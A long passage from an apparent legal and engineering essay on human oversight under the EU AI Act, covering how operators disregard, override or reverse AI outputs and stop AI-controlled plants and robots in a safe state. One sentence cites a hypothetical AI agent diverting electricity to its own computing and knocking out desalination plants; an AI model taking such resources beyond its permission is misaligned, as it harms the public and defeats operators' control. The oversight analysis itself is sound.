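Whether the duty covers the dosing model depends first on who uses it, and only then on what it does. The European Commission reads point 2 of Annex III as covering only operators that a Member State has identified as critical under the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The Commission's guidance on that directive, *Linee guida Commissione UE 11 settembre 2025 Direttiva CER* (2025), encourages governments to consider how large a disruption to an operator's service would be and how likely it is. A waterworks that supplies a large city probably qualifies, but one that supplies three villages may not, even though bad water would make the villagers just as ill.

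The same model could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in the next, and the provider might not know where it is high-risk. The Commission does not expect utilities to tell suppliers whether they have been identified as critical. It suggests that a critical utility can instead require compliance with the AI Act in its purchase contract, and that a provider can choose to build every copy to the high-risk standard. A court might read the law more broadly. The Commission uses a definition of critical infrastructure that covers facilities and systems necessary for an essential service, which could include a works that no government has formally identified.

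If the utility is on its government's list, the provider's best argument is recital 55, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 55*. The recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A pressure sensor fits that description because water flows without it. A model that chooses the chlorine dose every minute helps to run the plant, so the provider could argue that the recital excludes it.

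Taken literally, this would reward dependence on AI. A utility whose PLC can dose chlorine by its own rule doesn't need the model, so the model could be a safety component and would need an Article 14 override. If the utility removed the PLC rule, the model would become necessary and Article 14 might no longer apply, even though the operator would then need an override most.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a good backup might count against high-risk status. Together, the recital and the guidelines could exclude the model whether or not the plant has a backup. In this waterworks, the backup argument is fairly weak because the safety instrumented system doesn't act on low chlorine.

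The articles themselves favour including the model. Too little chlorine can let germs reach customers, so the model's failure endangers health. Paragraph 1b applies to AI systems in general and has no exception for infrastructure, and a recital can't cancel an article. It would also be odd to treat the efficiency software in a household boiler as a safety component because the boiler might produce carbon monoxide, but not the software that disinfects a town's water.

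The model may even pass the purpose test. Chlorine is added to water to kill germs, so a provider selling a model to choose the dose would struggle to argue that its purpose is unrelated to health, even if the brochure promises only lower chemical bills. The draft guidelines make the test harder to pass because they focus on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a wrong dose can make people ill without damaging a pipe. However, Recital 55 also mentions systems that directly protect people's health and safety, which supports the operator's side on this point.

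A provider could cite recital 7 of the European Union's amending regulation in response. In it, the legislators explain that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, and they list automation and performance optimisation among the functions that are not safety functions. But the list covers only systems intended *solely* for such functions, and it narrows only the purpose test. Under the same recital, the definition still focuses on AI systems that could harm health and safety, which the dosing model plainly could.

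The provider has a better reply, which is that the failure test is too broad. Applied to infrastructure without limit, the test would cover almost every AI controller in a waterworks and leave the "not necessary" wording in recital 55 with little effect. A court might try to preserve some role for that wording, but it could do so without excluding the dosing model, for instance by asking whether the plant can run on its PLC rule when the model is off.

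The chlorine model is probably high-risk at a utility that its government has identified as critical, though no court has settled the point. A model that only forecasts the works' electricity demand probably isn't. The chlorine model's control of pump speeds is harder to classify, because a bad setting might only waste electricity or burst a water main. A provider that wanted to sell a separate pump-control model outside Article 14 would have to show that limits in the PLC keep the pressure safe whatever speed the model outputs.

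## Disregarding, overriding and reversing an AI output

If the chlorine model is high-risk, its provider must enable the operator to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14(4)(d)). The Act does not define any of these verbs. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard from the German standards body DIN, has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing. These three actions also need different equipment in a plant, and reversal is sometimes physically impossible.

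### One dose, three responses

Suppose the invented waterworks has been dosing 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water, and the model now calculates 1.2.

Disregarding an output means not using it. If the model only advises, the operator does nothing and the dose stays at 0.8. If the model writes its settings to the PLC, doing nothing lets the 1.2 take effect, so the operator needs a control that rejects the output before the PLC applies it. After a rejection, the PLC could hold 0.8 or switch to its own rule for setting the dose, and the operator should know in advance which it will do.

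Overriding means replacing the output with a value the operator chooses. The operator enters 1.0, the PLC doses 1.0, and the write-block stops the model from changing it a minute later. Doubting the model's 1.2 is enough reason to disregard it, but to override it the operator also needs a better number, perhaps from a laboratory test.

An operator reverses an output by undoing it after the plant has acted on it. If the PLC has already dosed at 1.2 for 20 minutes, the operator restores the previous setting of 0.8. This is easy if the PLC records earlier settings, but otherwise the operator has to guess the value.

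In the text of point (d) on the European Commission's page, the designated person chooses among these functions "in any particular situation". A person with only one function could not make that choice, which weakens any argument that the word "or" lets a provider supply just one.

### When reversal comes too late

Restoring the old set point affects only water that the works has not yet dosed. If the works treats 400 cubic metres an hour, the water then spends about 90 minutes in a 600-cubic-metre tank while the chlorine acts. During that time, the operator can close the outlet and dilute or neutralise the over-chlorinated water. Once the water has left the plant, the utility cannot recover it. The utility can flush the mains and warn its customers, but some of them may already have drunk the water.

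The provider could fairly argue that, read literally, the "output" is the number 1.2 and a button restoring 0.8 reverses it. But this reading does little to prevent or minimise risks to health, which is the aim in paragraph 2. If the effect is irreversible, oversight has to happen before the effect occurs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, treats reversibility as part of how serious a harm is and requires the Commission to consider it when deciding which categories of machine need a stricter assessment. A waterworks could likewise sort its AI outputs by how long operators have to correct each one.

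Several measures could prevent the irreversible case for the chlorine dose. Besides enforcing its maximum and minimum dose, the PLC can limit how much the dose changes in an hour. The operator can approve large changes before they take effect, as Sharma and Pursiainen recommend for high-consequence steps. A chlorine analyser at the tank's inlet gives the operator most of the 90 minutes to react, whereas one at the outlet gives almost none unless it also closes the valve.

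Google uses this kind of check in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based model that sends cooling commands every five minutes. The local control system checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out.

### Overriding one output, or taking over the process

An operator who changes the chlorine dose overrides one output, but the model still sets the pump speeds. In a manual takeover, the operator has to run the whole process.

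ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, defines a control point as any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. A transfer of control passes control points from one controller to another. The transfer does not itself include a command, so an operator can take over the waterworks completely without changing any settings.

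Overriding a single output can fail where a full takeover would not. Suppose the operator fixes the chlorine pump at 400 grams an hour while 400 cubic metres of water an hour pass through the works, giving a dose of 1 milligram per litre. If the model then raises the flow to 500 cubic metres an hour, the dose falls to 0.8 milligrams per litre, although the screen still shows the operator's setting. The PLC can prevent this by adjusting the chlorine pump to the flow. Otherwise, the operator has to take over both the pump and the flow. The provider's instructions should identify outputs that depend on each other in this way.

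ISO/IEC divide the transfer of control into disengagement, in which one controller releases the control points, and engagement, in which the other takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The pumps have no controller if the model releases them before the operator has confirmed, and they receive competing commands if the operator engages while the model is still writing to them. The PLC should therefore make both changes in one step and show on the HMI who has control.

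When operators override an AI, control can pass to another automatic system instead of a person. Google's operators could leave AI mode at any time and let the site's conventional rules run the cooling, so they did not have to manually control equipment monitored by thousands of sensors. Gamble and Gao list leaving AI mode as one of eight safety mechanisms and report average energy savings of around 30%, but they do not report how often operators used this option or how steady the cooling was afterwards.

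### Switching without a jump

Control engineers have long dealt with the mechanics of takeover. On an auto/manual station, which may be a physical panel or a window on the HMI, a selector determines whether the valve follows the automatic controller or a value the operator sets.

An AI might be holding an inlet valve at 62% open while the station's manual setting is still 40% from its last use. When an operator switches to manual, expecting the valve to stay where it is, it jumps to 40%. If flow is proportional to opening, this cuts the flow by about a third. The operator then has to deal with that disturbance as well as whatever made them take over.

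The remedy is for the station to keep copying the actual valve position into the manual setting while the AI is in control. When the operator switches to manual, the setting already reads 62%, so the valve doesn't move, and the operator adjusts it from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. McMillan considers it a "basic MUST for all loops" in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*

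The return to automatic control needs the same care, because a conventional controller has a memory. In simplified form, its output is a stored bias plus the gain multiplied by the error, which is the gap between target and measurement. Suppose the operator has moved the valve to 50%, the gain is 2 and the error is 3. If the controller still stores a bias of 62, it will calculate 62 + 2 × 3 = 68 and throw the valve open by 18 percentage points. McMillan gives the correction as:

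bias = manual output − gain × error

Here that is 50 − 6 = 44, so the controller starts at 44 + 6 = 50, where the operator left the valve. Some PLCs do this calculation automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PLC instruction that keeps recalculating the stored term needed to produce the manual value.

A smooth return to automatic control requires more than matching the output. The university course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* simulate a heater that someone runs by hand at 50% power for 400 seconds before turning on the controller. To avoid a disturbance, the notes add to output tracking the conditions that the target should start at the current measurement and the process should be close to steady. An operator can usually wait for the process to steady before handing control back, but seldom before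 taking over, because operators usually take over when something is wrong.

Using the current measurement as the target can be dangerous in a waterworks. If the chlorine has drifted down to 0.3 milligrams per litre, the PLC would adopt 0.3 as its target. The transfer would be smooth, but the water would stay under-treated. McMillan treats target tracking as optional, depending on the process and the operators, but the valve must never jump, whatever the target.

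A trained model may have no bias term to reset. If it calculates 70% when the operator has the valve at 50%, the PLC can still start from 50% and let the valve move by one percentage point a minute, which spreads the change over 20 minutes. The model also needs to receive the settings the operator used. Otherwise, a model that takes its own past outputs as inputs would calculate from settings that were never applied.

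### Returning control to the AI

The AI could regain control without anyone deciding that it should. The override might expire on a timer, the PLC might restart in AI mode after a power cut, or the cloud link might recover and the model might resume writing values. The operator would still believe that the dose was fixed at 1.0 and would have no reason to check. A technician working on a pump could be in more immediate danger.

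The heating network in Darmstadt automatically returns control to its model once the tank temperature is back in its permitted range. That works there because an automatic limit triggered the fallback, and the same measurement shows when the problem is over. But a person may have taken over for a reason that no sensor records, such as a smell of chlorine or a phone call about a burst main, and the model can't detect when that reason no longer applies.

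The European Union requires a machine's selected operating mode to override all others except the emergency stop. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. A worker who puts the warehouse robot in manual mode should therefore keep control until someone selects another mode. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

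An override that never expires can also do harm. If the night operator sets 1.0 and goes home, and the river turns muddy at seven, the day shift may wrongly assume that the model is adjusting the dose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's circular *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes two events at power plants in which manual overrides unintentionally disabled the automatic closing of ventilation valves, with no continuous indication that the function was off.

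A timer is still useful if it reminds the operator of the override instead of returning control to the model. The HMI can show the override for as long as it lasts, require the next shift to acknowledge it and sound an alert every half hour. When the operator wants to switch back to the model, the HMI should display the model's proposed settings beside the live ones and confirm that its data are current before the operator approves the change.

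### Correctable at all times

The Machinery Regulation has a separate rule for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying autonomy. It must be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine so that it stays inherently safe. This rule could bind the maker of the warehouse robot from January 2027.

The rule is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because it omits the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". It is vaguer in others, because it does not require the person beside the robot to make the correction and does not define whether correcting means steering, stopping or changing the software. A maker could also argue that a model it froze before sale no longer evolves and so falls outside the rule.

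The same part of the regulation limits what people may do. Control systems must prevent both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only with a view of its working area. The European Union evidently did not think more human control is always safer.

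### When the human is wrong

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an automatic safety system that was responding correctly. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping as steam. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the control room instruments showed the valve as closed. No instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core, so the staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected vessel, where the level was high.

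The chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) shows how quickly the operators acted. Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes into the accident. The operators stopped one at about four and a half minutes and another at about ten and a half, apparently because the high level suggested the system had too much water. They restarted the flow a minute or so later but ran it only intermittently. A little under two hours into the accident, after they had also switched off the main coolant pumps, the core began to overheat. The reactor partly melted, but the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

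This is good evidence that an override can cause an accident, but weaker evidence for excluding people from control. Operators also ended the leak by closing off the stuck valve after about 2.3 hours, which no automatic system had done, though they needed better information much sooner.

The NRC also allowed some overrides. Its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), sent to plants with Westinghouse reactors, told operators not to override automatic safety features unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe, and not to act on a single reading when others could confirm it. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators had to keep them running until the plant met set conditions, including 20 minutes of operation with the cooling water at least 50 degrees below boiling point.

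A waterworks operator could make the same kind of mistake if dirt on the chlorine analyser made it read 0.2 when the true value was 0.8. The operator might overrule a correct model and add too much chlorine to the town's water. A second analyser or a quick manual test would expose the fault.

The objection is harder to answer for AI that performs a safety function. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and starts a shutdown. If Article 14 applies to it, point (d) requires that an operator be able to disregard or reverse the shutdown, which is close to what the staff did at Three Mile Island. Without the exception Parliament wanted for harmful interference, the provider has to rely on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to require a confirming measurement or a second person before an override but would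 be difficult to read as allowing a complete ban.

### How plants restrict a bypass

Plants have long dealt with this problem in their safety instrumented systems. They sometimes have to bypass, or switch off, one of a system's functions, for instance to replace a failed sensor. *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), from the British Fluid Power Association (BFPA), gives the industry rule, which is to obtain authorisation before disabling or overriding safety equipment. The rule also covers alarms and monitoring equipment whose failure could contribute to a fatal accident.

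A bypass needs more than authorisation, because people forget about bypasses. In the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, a series on the main safety standard for process plants, Marszal insists on a time limit and on measures to compensate for the missing protection. If a tank's overfill trip is out of service, someone might watch the level in person while the plant fills the tank more slowly. Whoever requests the bypass must also check that the trip isn't right and the tank isn't actually full.

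Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also wants some protection built into the design. Its *Control systems* lists preventing manual actions that might initiate a hazard as one of the functions of such systems. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, HSE advises inspectors to look for controlled access to software functions and, wherever reasonably practicable, independence between control and safety. That guidance applies even to safety functions that reduce a risk by a factor of ten or less.

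A plant can give operators broad freedom to override an AI if its safety systems are independent of the AI. Bypassing the dosing model should leave the safety instrumented system and the PLC's limits in place, and these should constrain the operator's commands as they did the model's. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, tells plants to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system as part of their safety procedures. Bypassing the AI is then routine, unlike bypassing the safety system.

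### Which overrides to allow

The operator on shift should be free to disregard the model, override a dose, restore an earlier one or take over the whole process, provided that the new settings stay within the PLC's limits. A mistake within those limits can still do harm, so the HMI should show an independent reading beside the one the operator is reacting to. Making a lone night operator wait for permission would usually be worse than accepting that risk.

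A second person should agree before anyone bypasses a function of the safety instrumented system, widens the PLC's limits or cancels a shutdown that a safety AI has started. This check comes from plant practice, not from Article 14. The delay is tolerable because the plant stays protected while the operator waits. A utility with one operator at night needs someone on call who can judge the request, or the shutdown has to stay in place until morning.

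The ordinary HMI should block commands that would create an immediate hazard, such as restarting a pump while its safety trip is active. The button that shuts out the AI must never also switch off a safety function. Blocks need careful design, because a command that looks dangerous may be the right one in an emergency. If the chlorine store leaks, for example, the operator has to shut off the supply, and a rule against setting the chlorine dose to zero would prevent this. The PLC should accept the zero and keep the untreated water from leaving the works.

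## Stopping in a safe state

An operator who overrides the AI or takes over the process keeps the plant running. Sometimes it is better to stop, and Article 14(4)(e) requires a way to stop in a safe state. How to reach that state depends on whether the stop button halts the AI, the machine or the whole process.

### What the button stops

In the hypothetical waterworks, a button that stops the AI removes the dosing model from control, and the PLC keeps the pumps running. A button that stops the machine cuts power to the chlorine pump, but water keeps flowing, so the tank soon fills with undisinfected water. A button that brings the whole process to a safe state closes the outlet, stops the pumps in order and lets the town draw on stored water. An operator in a hurry could press the wrong button, so each label should list what stops and what keeps running.

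Perez points out that instructions an AI agent has already issued may still take effect after the agent is halted, so a stop button has to do more than prevent new outputs. If the model has sent the PLC a pump schedule for the next six hours, the PLC will follow it unless the stop button also clears the queue.

A stop doesn't meet the requirement in point (e) if the model halts and the chlorine dose then drifts to a dangerous level. The text on the European Commission's page refers to interrupting "the system", meaning the AI system, so a provider could argue that it only has to leave its own software in good order, with no half-written commands. But that reading makes the words "in a safe state" almost redundant, because a halted program harms people only through the equipment it was controlling. It also fits badly with the aim of oversight in paragraph 2.

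Point (e) lets the provider use a "similar procedure" instead of a button, which suits a plant that needs an hour and a dozen steps to shut down. But the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one, as Perez observes, so providers have to look to older engineering rules.

### Emergency stops on machines

For a robot arm or the warehouse robot, the duty to stop safely comes from the Machinery Regulation, since Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The regulation's consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a complete standstill and takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the energy supply to the actuators concerned must be cut off. If the work requires a stop that leaves the energy supply on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

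Most machines also need an emergency stop. It must be easy to see and reach, work in every operating mode, and stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, such as opening a press that has trapped someone's hand. If machines work together, the emergency stop must also shut down any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

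The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the risk calls for. The emergency stop must also be a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't fit one in place of a guard.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which engineers know as ISO 13850, requires that one human action start the emergency stop and that the machine then finish stopping without further help. The stop must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The person pressing the button must not have to consider what will happen next, so the designer has to plan for that in advance, including any shutdown sequence. This is a good test for an AI stop button too. The design is incomplete if the waterworks operator has to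 work out whether pressing the button will leave the town without chlorine.

### A robot arm with a load

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories for designers to choose from. According to Schneider Electric, the choice depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. A designer would make this choice for, say, an arm that lifts 15-kilogram castings onto a pallet while an AI model chooses the grip and the path.

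A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. If the arm is holding a casting, even a small sideways swing could hit someone. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that this stop can wear the joint brakes and advises using it only when unavoidable.

In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while the arm slows down along its path and lose it once the arm stops. This is usually gentler on the load, but it requires working motor control. Universal Robots therefore uses category 1 for the emergency stop and category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault.

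A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in position. Universal Robots uses it for protective stops, for instance when a worker walks into the arm's area and the arm needs to resume afterwards. Because a fault could set a powered arm moving again, IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow category 2 for emergency stops.

The category describes what the arm does, so the casting needs separate attention. If an electromagnet holds the casting and the stop cuts all power, the casting falls even if the arm stops gently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must not drop a piece it is holding, even when the power fails. ISO notes that magnetic chucks, which grip workpieces, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. The designer could give the magnet its own backed-up power supply or use a gripper that a spring holds shut. The duty to cut the energy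 supply covers only "the actuators concerned", so the stop could cut power to the joints and keep the magnet on.

The AI further complicates a category 1 stop because the arm brakes along the path the model generated, and that path may be the reason someone pressed the button. The arm's own controller therefore has to store the next stretch of path and brake along it without input from the model. If the path itself is dangerous, a category 0 stop may be better despite the swing.

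### When there is no safe "off"

On 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Perez recounts that the handbrakes could not hold the train alone, so it was safe only while a running locomotive supplied air to its other brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Air leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

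Many industrial processes are like this. The table lists four of them, each with a reasonable safe state for when the AI has to stop and the equipment that keeps the process in that state.

| Process | Safe state | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Supply matches demand, with frequency and voltage within limits | Generators and their speed governors, protective relays, conventional dispatch |
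| Glass furnace | Glass molten at a steady temperature | Burners, combustion air, cooling of the brickwork |
| Exothermic reactor | Feed closed and temperature falling | Coolant pump, stirrer, temperature and pressure sensors |
| Water supply | Disinfected water under pressure | Pumps and chlorine dosing, or a reservoir with enough water |

**Power grid.** Wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Suppose an AI controls a large battery that is delivering 100 megawatts when the operator halts the AI. If the battery's output drops to zero at once, other power stations must immediately supply the missing 100 megawatts. It is better to hold the output steady and then lower it by 10 megawatts a minute while another station takes over. Holding the output steady only works for a short time, because the battery runs down and demand changes. As a last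 resort, grid operators can disconnect some districts to keep power on in the rest. That harms the people who lose power, but a complete blackout would harm far more people and could take days to reverse.

A glass furnace can have two safe states, depending on the fault. It burns day and night for years, and if it goes cold, the glass sets and the brickwork can crack. If the AI that adjusts the burners malfunctions, the safe response is therefore to let a conventional controller hold the temperature. But if the combustion-air fan fails, unburnt gas could collect and explode, so the burner safety system has to close the gas valves at once, even though the glass will start to cool and the furnace may be damaged.

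A needless stop that ruined the furnace but hurt nobody might still satisfy Article 14, because paragraph 2 covers health, safety and fundamental rights but not property. ISO's definition of an emergency stop also covers damage to the machine or to work in progress. A plant owner who wants the AI's stop to protect the furnace should put that in the purchase contract.

**Exothermic reactor.** An exothermic reaction gives off heat and generally speeds up as it gets hotter. Imagine 5 tonnes of liquid that gives off 100 kilowatts at 80 °C while the cooling removes exactly as much. Someone cuts all the power. The coolant pump and stirrer stop, but the reaction doesn't. If it takes 2.5 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by one degree, the temperature starts to rise by

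100 ÷ (5,000 × 2.5) = 0.008 °C per second,

or about half a degree a minute. If the reaction doubles its speed with every 10 degrees, which is a common rule of thumb, the first 10 degrees take about 15 minutes, the next 10 about seven and a half, and the 10 after that less than four. (This ignores heat lost through the walls and the gradual using up of the ingredients, which both slow the rise.)

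The stop therefore has to close the feed first and keep cooling and stirring until the batch is cold. Perez describes a common design in which a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. Here, springs could close the feed valve and open the coolant valve. But a spring can't run a pump, so the pump needs backup power, or the plant needs another way to stop the reaction, such as a tank of cold liquid that drains into the reactor by gravity.

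When safety requires stopping steps to happen in a particular order, that order should not be left to memory, and the Machinery Regulation calls for devices that enforce it. An AI that normally sequences the valves is a poor choice for enforcing the order, since it may be what the operator is trying to stop.

**Water supply.** If the waterworks has 2,400 cubic metres of clean water in a reservoir and the town uses 400 an hour, the operator can close the works' outlet for six hours. After that the pressure falls, hydrants run dry and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes. Closing the outlet is therefore a safe state with a time limit, and the HMI should show how much time is left. The operator should first shut out the model and let the PLC dose by its own rule, which has no such limit, and close the outlet only if the dose itself is in doubt.

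Halting the AI may also come too late to restore a safe state. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. In this scenario, stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and full supply takes days to return. Israel does depend on desalination in this way, and in September 2026 a bloom of microbes shut down most of its capacity, with no AI involved.

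A plant shutdown can itself be dangerous, so the rules on who may order one are stricter than those on who may press a machine's emergency stop button. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar division would work for AI in a plant. Anyone in the control room could halt the AI if a sound fallback controller takes over, while a trained operator would decide whether to shut down the process.

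### A robot that stops in the wrong place

The warehouse robot can stop within a metre or two, but it may stop in a fire exit or on a forklift crossing. The Machinery Regulation's general rules on stopping, including the emergency stop, don't apply to a mobile machine's travel. Instead, the machine must be able to slow down, brake and remain stationary safely at every load, speed and gradient the maker allows. A remote supervisor can move an autonomous machine to a safe position only while its protective devices are working.

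The advantage of stopping on the spot is that it needs only brakes. It is the right response when someone is in the robot's path or when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Driving to a safe place requires working sensors, steering and navigation, any of which may have failed. It also takes time, during which the robot could hit someone. But a robot that stops in a fire exit during an evacuation may endanger more people than one that drives three metres further at walking pace.

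Railways have faced the same choice. Perez explains that on current trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. The drawback became clear at Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed down onto the track. A robot that keeps moving after someone tells it to stop could frighten people in the same way, so it should immediately use a light or spoken message to show that it has received the command and is clearing the way.

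The warehouse could give the two responses separate controls. The button on the robot's body would always stop it on the spot. Another command, which a fire alarm could also trigger, would send robots that are working normally to marked parking areas at low speed. If a robot has already stopped in a doorway, staff need a way to release its brakes and push it clear, or a hand-held controller that moves it only while someone holds down a button.

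Route planning can prevent much of the problem. A robot could wait short of a fire exit or crossing until there is room for it on the far side. The map of these places should be stored outside the AI model, so that a planning error can't make the robot wait in one.

### Who defines the safe state

The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system. It knows how the model behaves when it halts, but it doesn't know the plant as well as the deployer does. The waterworks provider, for example, can't tell from its office how large the town's reservoir is or whether the hospital has its own tank.

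Suppose the provider's instructions define the safe state as "model off, chlorine pump held at its last setting". The utility's engineers object that the dose would fall when the morning flow rises, and want the PLC to adjust the pump to the flow instead.

Before the purchase, the utility can make its version a condition of the contract. Afterwards, it must follow the provider's instructions or, if they present a risk, suspend the system. Perez notes that it then has to inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Because the flow rises every morning, the utility should stop using the model until the provider corrects the instructions or agrees to the PLC rule.

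The utility could also change the stop function. Programming its own PLC is unlikely to cause legal trouble if the instructions leave that task to the utility. But if it substantially modifies the AI system, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez observes that the Act intends this help for assessing conformity, not for stopping the system. The utility could therefore have a duty to supply a safe stop without having any control over the cloud server.

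No authority is likely to settle the question quickly. Market surveillance authorities can require a risky system to be withdrawn or recalled, which can include disabling its use, but they cannot order that a running system be put into a safe state. If the two companies disagree and neither acts, the operator has a stop button with no agreed result.

It works best if the provider defines what the AI does when it stops, including how quickly its outputs cease and what happens to queued commands, and the utility defines the plant's safe state. The provider should also state what the plant needs for a safe stop, such as a PLC that can dose without the model, and exclude plants that lack it from the intended purpose. When the two disagree about the process, the utility's judgement should normally prevail, because the utility knows what lies downstream. But if the utility wants a cheaper stop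 that the provider considers unsafe, the provider should refuse the sale.

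## Why an override may have to work without a network

Even if the utility and the provider in the invented waterworks agreed on a safe state and fitted a good stop button, the night operator could not use the button if it were on a web page and the internet link were down. Article 14 has no rule for this, so the duty to provide an offline override has to be argued for.

The closest published argument is in NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for the US National Society of Professional Engineers. Its author, Steve Yates, points out that Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act require human oversight throughout use and contain no exception for lost connections. (He gives August 2026 as the starting date, which the July amendments have since postponed.) Yates mainly wants the limits on an AI system and the record of its decisions to stay on site. The case for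 a human override needs four premises:

1. People must be able to oversee the AI effectively for as long as it is in use, and to override its output "in any particular situation".
2. Losing the network is a foreseeable situation.
3. The AI can still cause harm while the network is down, because a model on site keeps acting or the last setting from the cloud stays in force.
4. An override that travels over the network doesn't work then.

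If all four are true, at least one means of override has to work without the network.

### Whether a disconnected AI is still in use

Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that people be able to oversee the AI systems it covers "during the period in which they are in use". If the link to a cloud model fails and the PLC keeps dosing chlorine at the model's last value, that output still determines what goes into the water, and point (d) gives the operator power over the output. This weakens any argument by the provider that the period of use ends when the link fails because the PLC is then only holding a number. The maker of the warehouse robot couldn't use that argument, because the robot's model runs on board.

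The meaning of "in any particular situation" is easier to dispute. The phrase qualifies the operator's decision not to use the system or to reject its output. A provider could read it as letting the operator judge each case separately, as when a teacher rejects an AI's grade for one pupil and accepts the rest. On that reading, the phrase doesn't require the control to work in every technical condition.

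The drafters may well have had that in mind, but paragraph 4 requires that the operator be *enabled* to decide, and a decision the operator can't carry out is of little use. The sensible reading is that an override must work in the situations a provider can foresee. A fully literal reading would go too far, because it would require an override that works even in a flooded control room.

A provider could also point to the section on failed network connections in the Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted a year before the AI Act. The legislators evidently knew how to write such a rule but didn't put one in Article 14. They had no need to repeat it for machines, because both laws were then going to apply to a machine's AI. But the omission leaves a gap for a chlorine model in a waterworks, and it is hard to tell whether anyone intended that.

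### How foreseeable a lost connection is

Satellite providers commonly promise that a connection will work 99.9% of the time. Yates calculates that this permits about 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year, and many contracts don't count outages shorter than a minute. The waterworks model writes new settings every minute, so it could miss about 526 updates a year without the provider breaking its promise.

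Some outages are much longer than that allowance. In February 2024, one wrongly configured piece of equipment took down a US carrier's wireless network for 12 hours and affected 125 million devices. In July 2025, a software failure cut a satellite provider's global connectivity to 16% for two and a half hours. NSPE presents these as ordinary infrastructure failures unrelated to AI. Large networks fail this way even without bad weather, so a provider can't call an outage unforeseeable.

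Connections also tend to fail when a plant is already in difficulty. A storm can bring down a phone line and muddy the river at the same time. CISA, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises operators to assume that telecommunications, internet and vendor connections "will be unreliable" in a conflict.

Sometimes the utility will cut the network connection itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital systems from all other networks during an attack and keep the service running, possibly for an extended period. They warn that isolation will trigger manual processes. It would also cut the utility off from its cloud model during the attack.

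The provider would have a weak defence if it wrote in its instructions that the model needs a permanent connection, and then treated a plant without one as outside the intended purpose. Nobody chooses to use the model without a link, and the outage interrupts proper use. The instruction would also be evidence that the provider foresaw the problem.

### What the AI can still do

On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, which hosts software for many companies, left owners of Eight Sleep beds unable to control them. According to AI Incident Database's *AWS Outage Reportedly Caused AI-Enabled Eight Sleep Smart Beds to Overheat*, the beds reportedly relied on a cloud-hosted deep learning algorithm to regulate temperature. During the outage, they stayed at their previous settings. According to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, some owners had the heat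 turned all the way up, others couldn't lower the bed from a sitting position, and one woman unplugged hers.

The mechanism is the same in the bed as in the waterworks, where the PLC may keep applying the model's last chlorine dose after rain has muddied the river. The two systems are otherwise very different, and the bed's fault was in the hosting, not in the AI.

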